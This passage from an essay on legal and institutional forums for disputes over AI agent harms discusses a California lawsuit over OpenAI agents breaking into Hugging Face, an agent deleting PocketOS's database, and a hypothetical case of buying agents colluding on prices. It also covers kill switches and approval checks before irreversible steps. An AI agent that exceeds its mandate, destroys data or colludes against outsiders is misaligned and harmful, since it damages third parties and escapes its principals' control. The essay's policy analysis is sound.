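The clearest example is *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, which California filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), the state alleges that 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

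OpenAI was in effect both provider and principal here, since it built the agents and gave them their tasks. Even if it had held a perfect private hearing and found that the agents exceeded their mandate, Hugging Face would still have had to clean up after the attack, and the public would have learned only what OpenAI chose to publish. The finding would also have mattered little to Hugging Face, because the break-in would have done the same damage if OpenAI had ordered it.

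OpenAI and Hugging Face could settle the cleanup costs between themselves, perhaps through an arbitrator. But California is asking for civil penalties and stronger safeguards, which protect people who are not party to any agreement. A court can also compel evidence. The outside investigators' terms did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, but California can ask for the training records, and a judge can decide whether OpenAI must produce them.

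A lawsuit has its own drawbacks. It may take years, while OpenAI's models change every few months, and a settlement could leave the main questions unanswered. The case is also mainly about whether OpenAI took enough care, so it may give little guidance on how to read an instruction.

Sometimes an agent hurts outsiders by doing exactly what its principal asked. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent whose task is to find the lowest price. It could agree with other buyers' agents that none of them will pay suppliers more than a set amount. The buyers would be pleased, so none would complain of a broken mandate. Only the suppliers or a competition authority would have reason to object, and they need a court or regulator that can hear them.

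### Proposals for new institutions

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture". An independent registry would tie every AI agent to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal documents would set what the agent may do, and software would check each act, as it happens, against those documents and the law then in force. Whoever is responsible for an agent could revoke its authority through what the paper calls a legal kill switch.

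The registry would be useful even to an ordinary court, because a victim of harm caused by an agent would know whom to sue and the checks would leave a record. But the software still has to evaluate terms like "walking distance" at the moment of acting, so the architecture makes some disputes about meaning arise earlier but doesn't remove them. The paper lists several limits of the design, including poor drafting, participants who never register and liability that the ordinary courts would still have to decide. It also leaves open who would govern the registry and whether the design works in practice. Registration seems justified for agents that control power stations or large payments, but for one that books three hotel nights, the burden could exceed the benefit.

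*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates its own work. It proposes splitting these jobs among three independent branches, as many constitutions do. One branch would set the rules, another would act, and the third would check the result before the system releases it or takes any irreversible step. Disputed cases would go to a "Judicial DAO", an online organization that runs partly on blockchain programs and includes human panels.

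Checking before an irreversible step is the best part of this proposal. A court could only have awarded PocketOS damages after the agent deleted its database, but a reviewer who had to approve the deletion could have stopped it. These checks cause delay, so they should apply only to a short list of dangerous actions.

The rest of Ruan's proposal has little evidence behind it. Its case study, a settlement of payments across several countries, was invented to illustrate the design, so it can't show that real parties would accept the panels' rulings or that the panels would rule correctly. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the foundation's own token would help run the system, which raises the same worries about financial stakes as online juries do. He acknowledges that more work is needed on when everyone would accept such rulings.

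An ombudsman may suit small claims better. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service decides complaints against financial firms. It charges customers nothing and publishes its decisions, which bind the firm if the customer accepts them. A similar body for AI agents could demand the log from the provider and build a public record of how it interprets phrases like "$200 a night". Providers would object to paying fees for weak claims, and some would settle just to avoid the fee. The ombudsman could limit this by rejecting hopeless complaints early. Legislators would also have to make membership compulsory, because the providers with the worst records would be the least likely to volunteer.

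### Which forum for which stakes?

A more careful forum is worth its cost only if it prevents enough mistakes. Suppose a human reviewer costs $50 more per case than an AI judge and cuts the chance of a wrong ruling from 15% to 5%. On a $42 claim, that improvement is worth 0.10 × $42, or $4.20. It becomes worth the $50 only when the amount in dispute exceeds

$50 / 0.10 = $500

This counts only the money that a wrong ruling would give to the wrong party. If 500 other customers have the same complaint and one good ruling would settle all their cases, the improvement is worth 500 × $4.20, or $2,100, which is much more than the reviewer costs.

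For a single small claim like the hotel firm's, the provider should therefore decide first, and it may use an AI judge. This is fast and free for the firm. But the provider may reject good claims because it expects most people to give up, so the firm needs a cheap way to take its claim to a small-claims court or an ombudsman.

Banks should decide whether a customer allowed an agent to pay at all, because they can stop the next payment immediately. They are a poor choice for deciding what "refundable" meant, because refunding every such complaint by chargeback would make hotels pay for misreadings they had no part in. Customers should be able to tell their bank with one click that an agent may no longer pay, since so much depends on that notice under both regulations.

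Online juries fit disputes in which all the evidence is already public and the money is on deposit, such as whether a finished website matches its published specification. They are cheap, and neither side appoints them. They are seriously limited in cases that depend on private logs or a close reading, because they can't demand evidence and don't give reasons for their decisions.

A business that loses a database or accepts 12,000 bad contracts has enough at stake to pay for arbitration or a lawsuit. An arbitrator with technical experience may understand the logs sooner and can keep trade secrets private. A court is better if the developer of the underlying model never agreed to arbitrate. It is also better if the question will come up again, because its ruling is public and other courts can follow it. But a court will usually be slower, and the business may not want its security failures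 on the public record.

When thousands of users suffer the same small loss, none of them would investigate the provider alone. A regulator such as the FTC can demand documents and testimony from the provider without waiting for each user to prove a claim. But regulators choose their cases, and their priorities can change with their leadership, so users should keep their own right to sue or to bring a group claim.

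A public court should rule on cases of serious harm to outsiders, regardless of what the agent's mandate permitted. Outside investigators should establish the technical facts before logs disappear and companies retire the models. A judge or regulator should set the terms of the investigators' access. Companies may be less open with investigators whose findings can be used against them, but that loss is better than letting the company under investigation decide which period the investigators examine.
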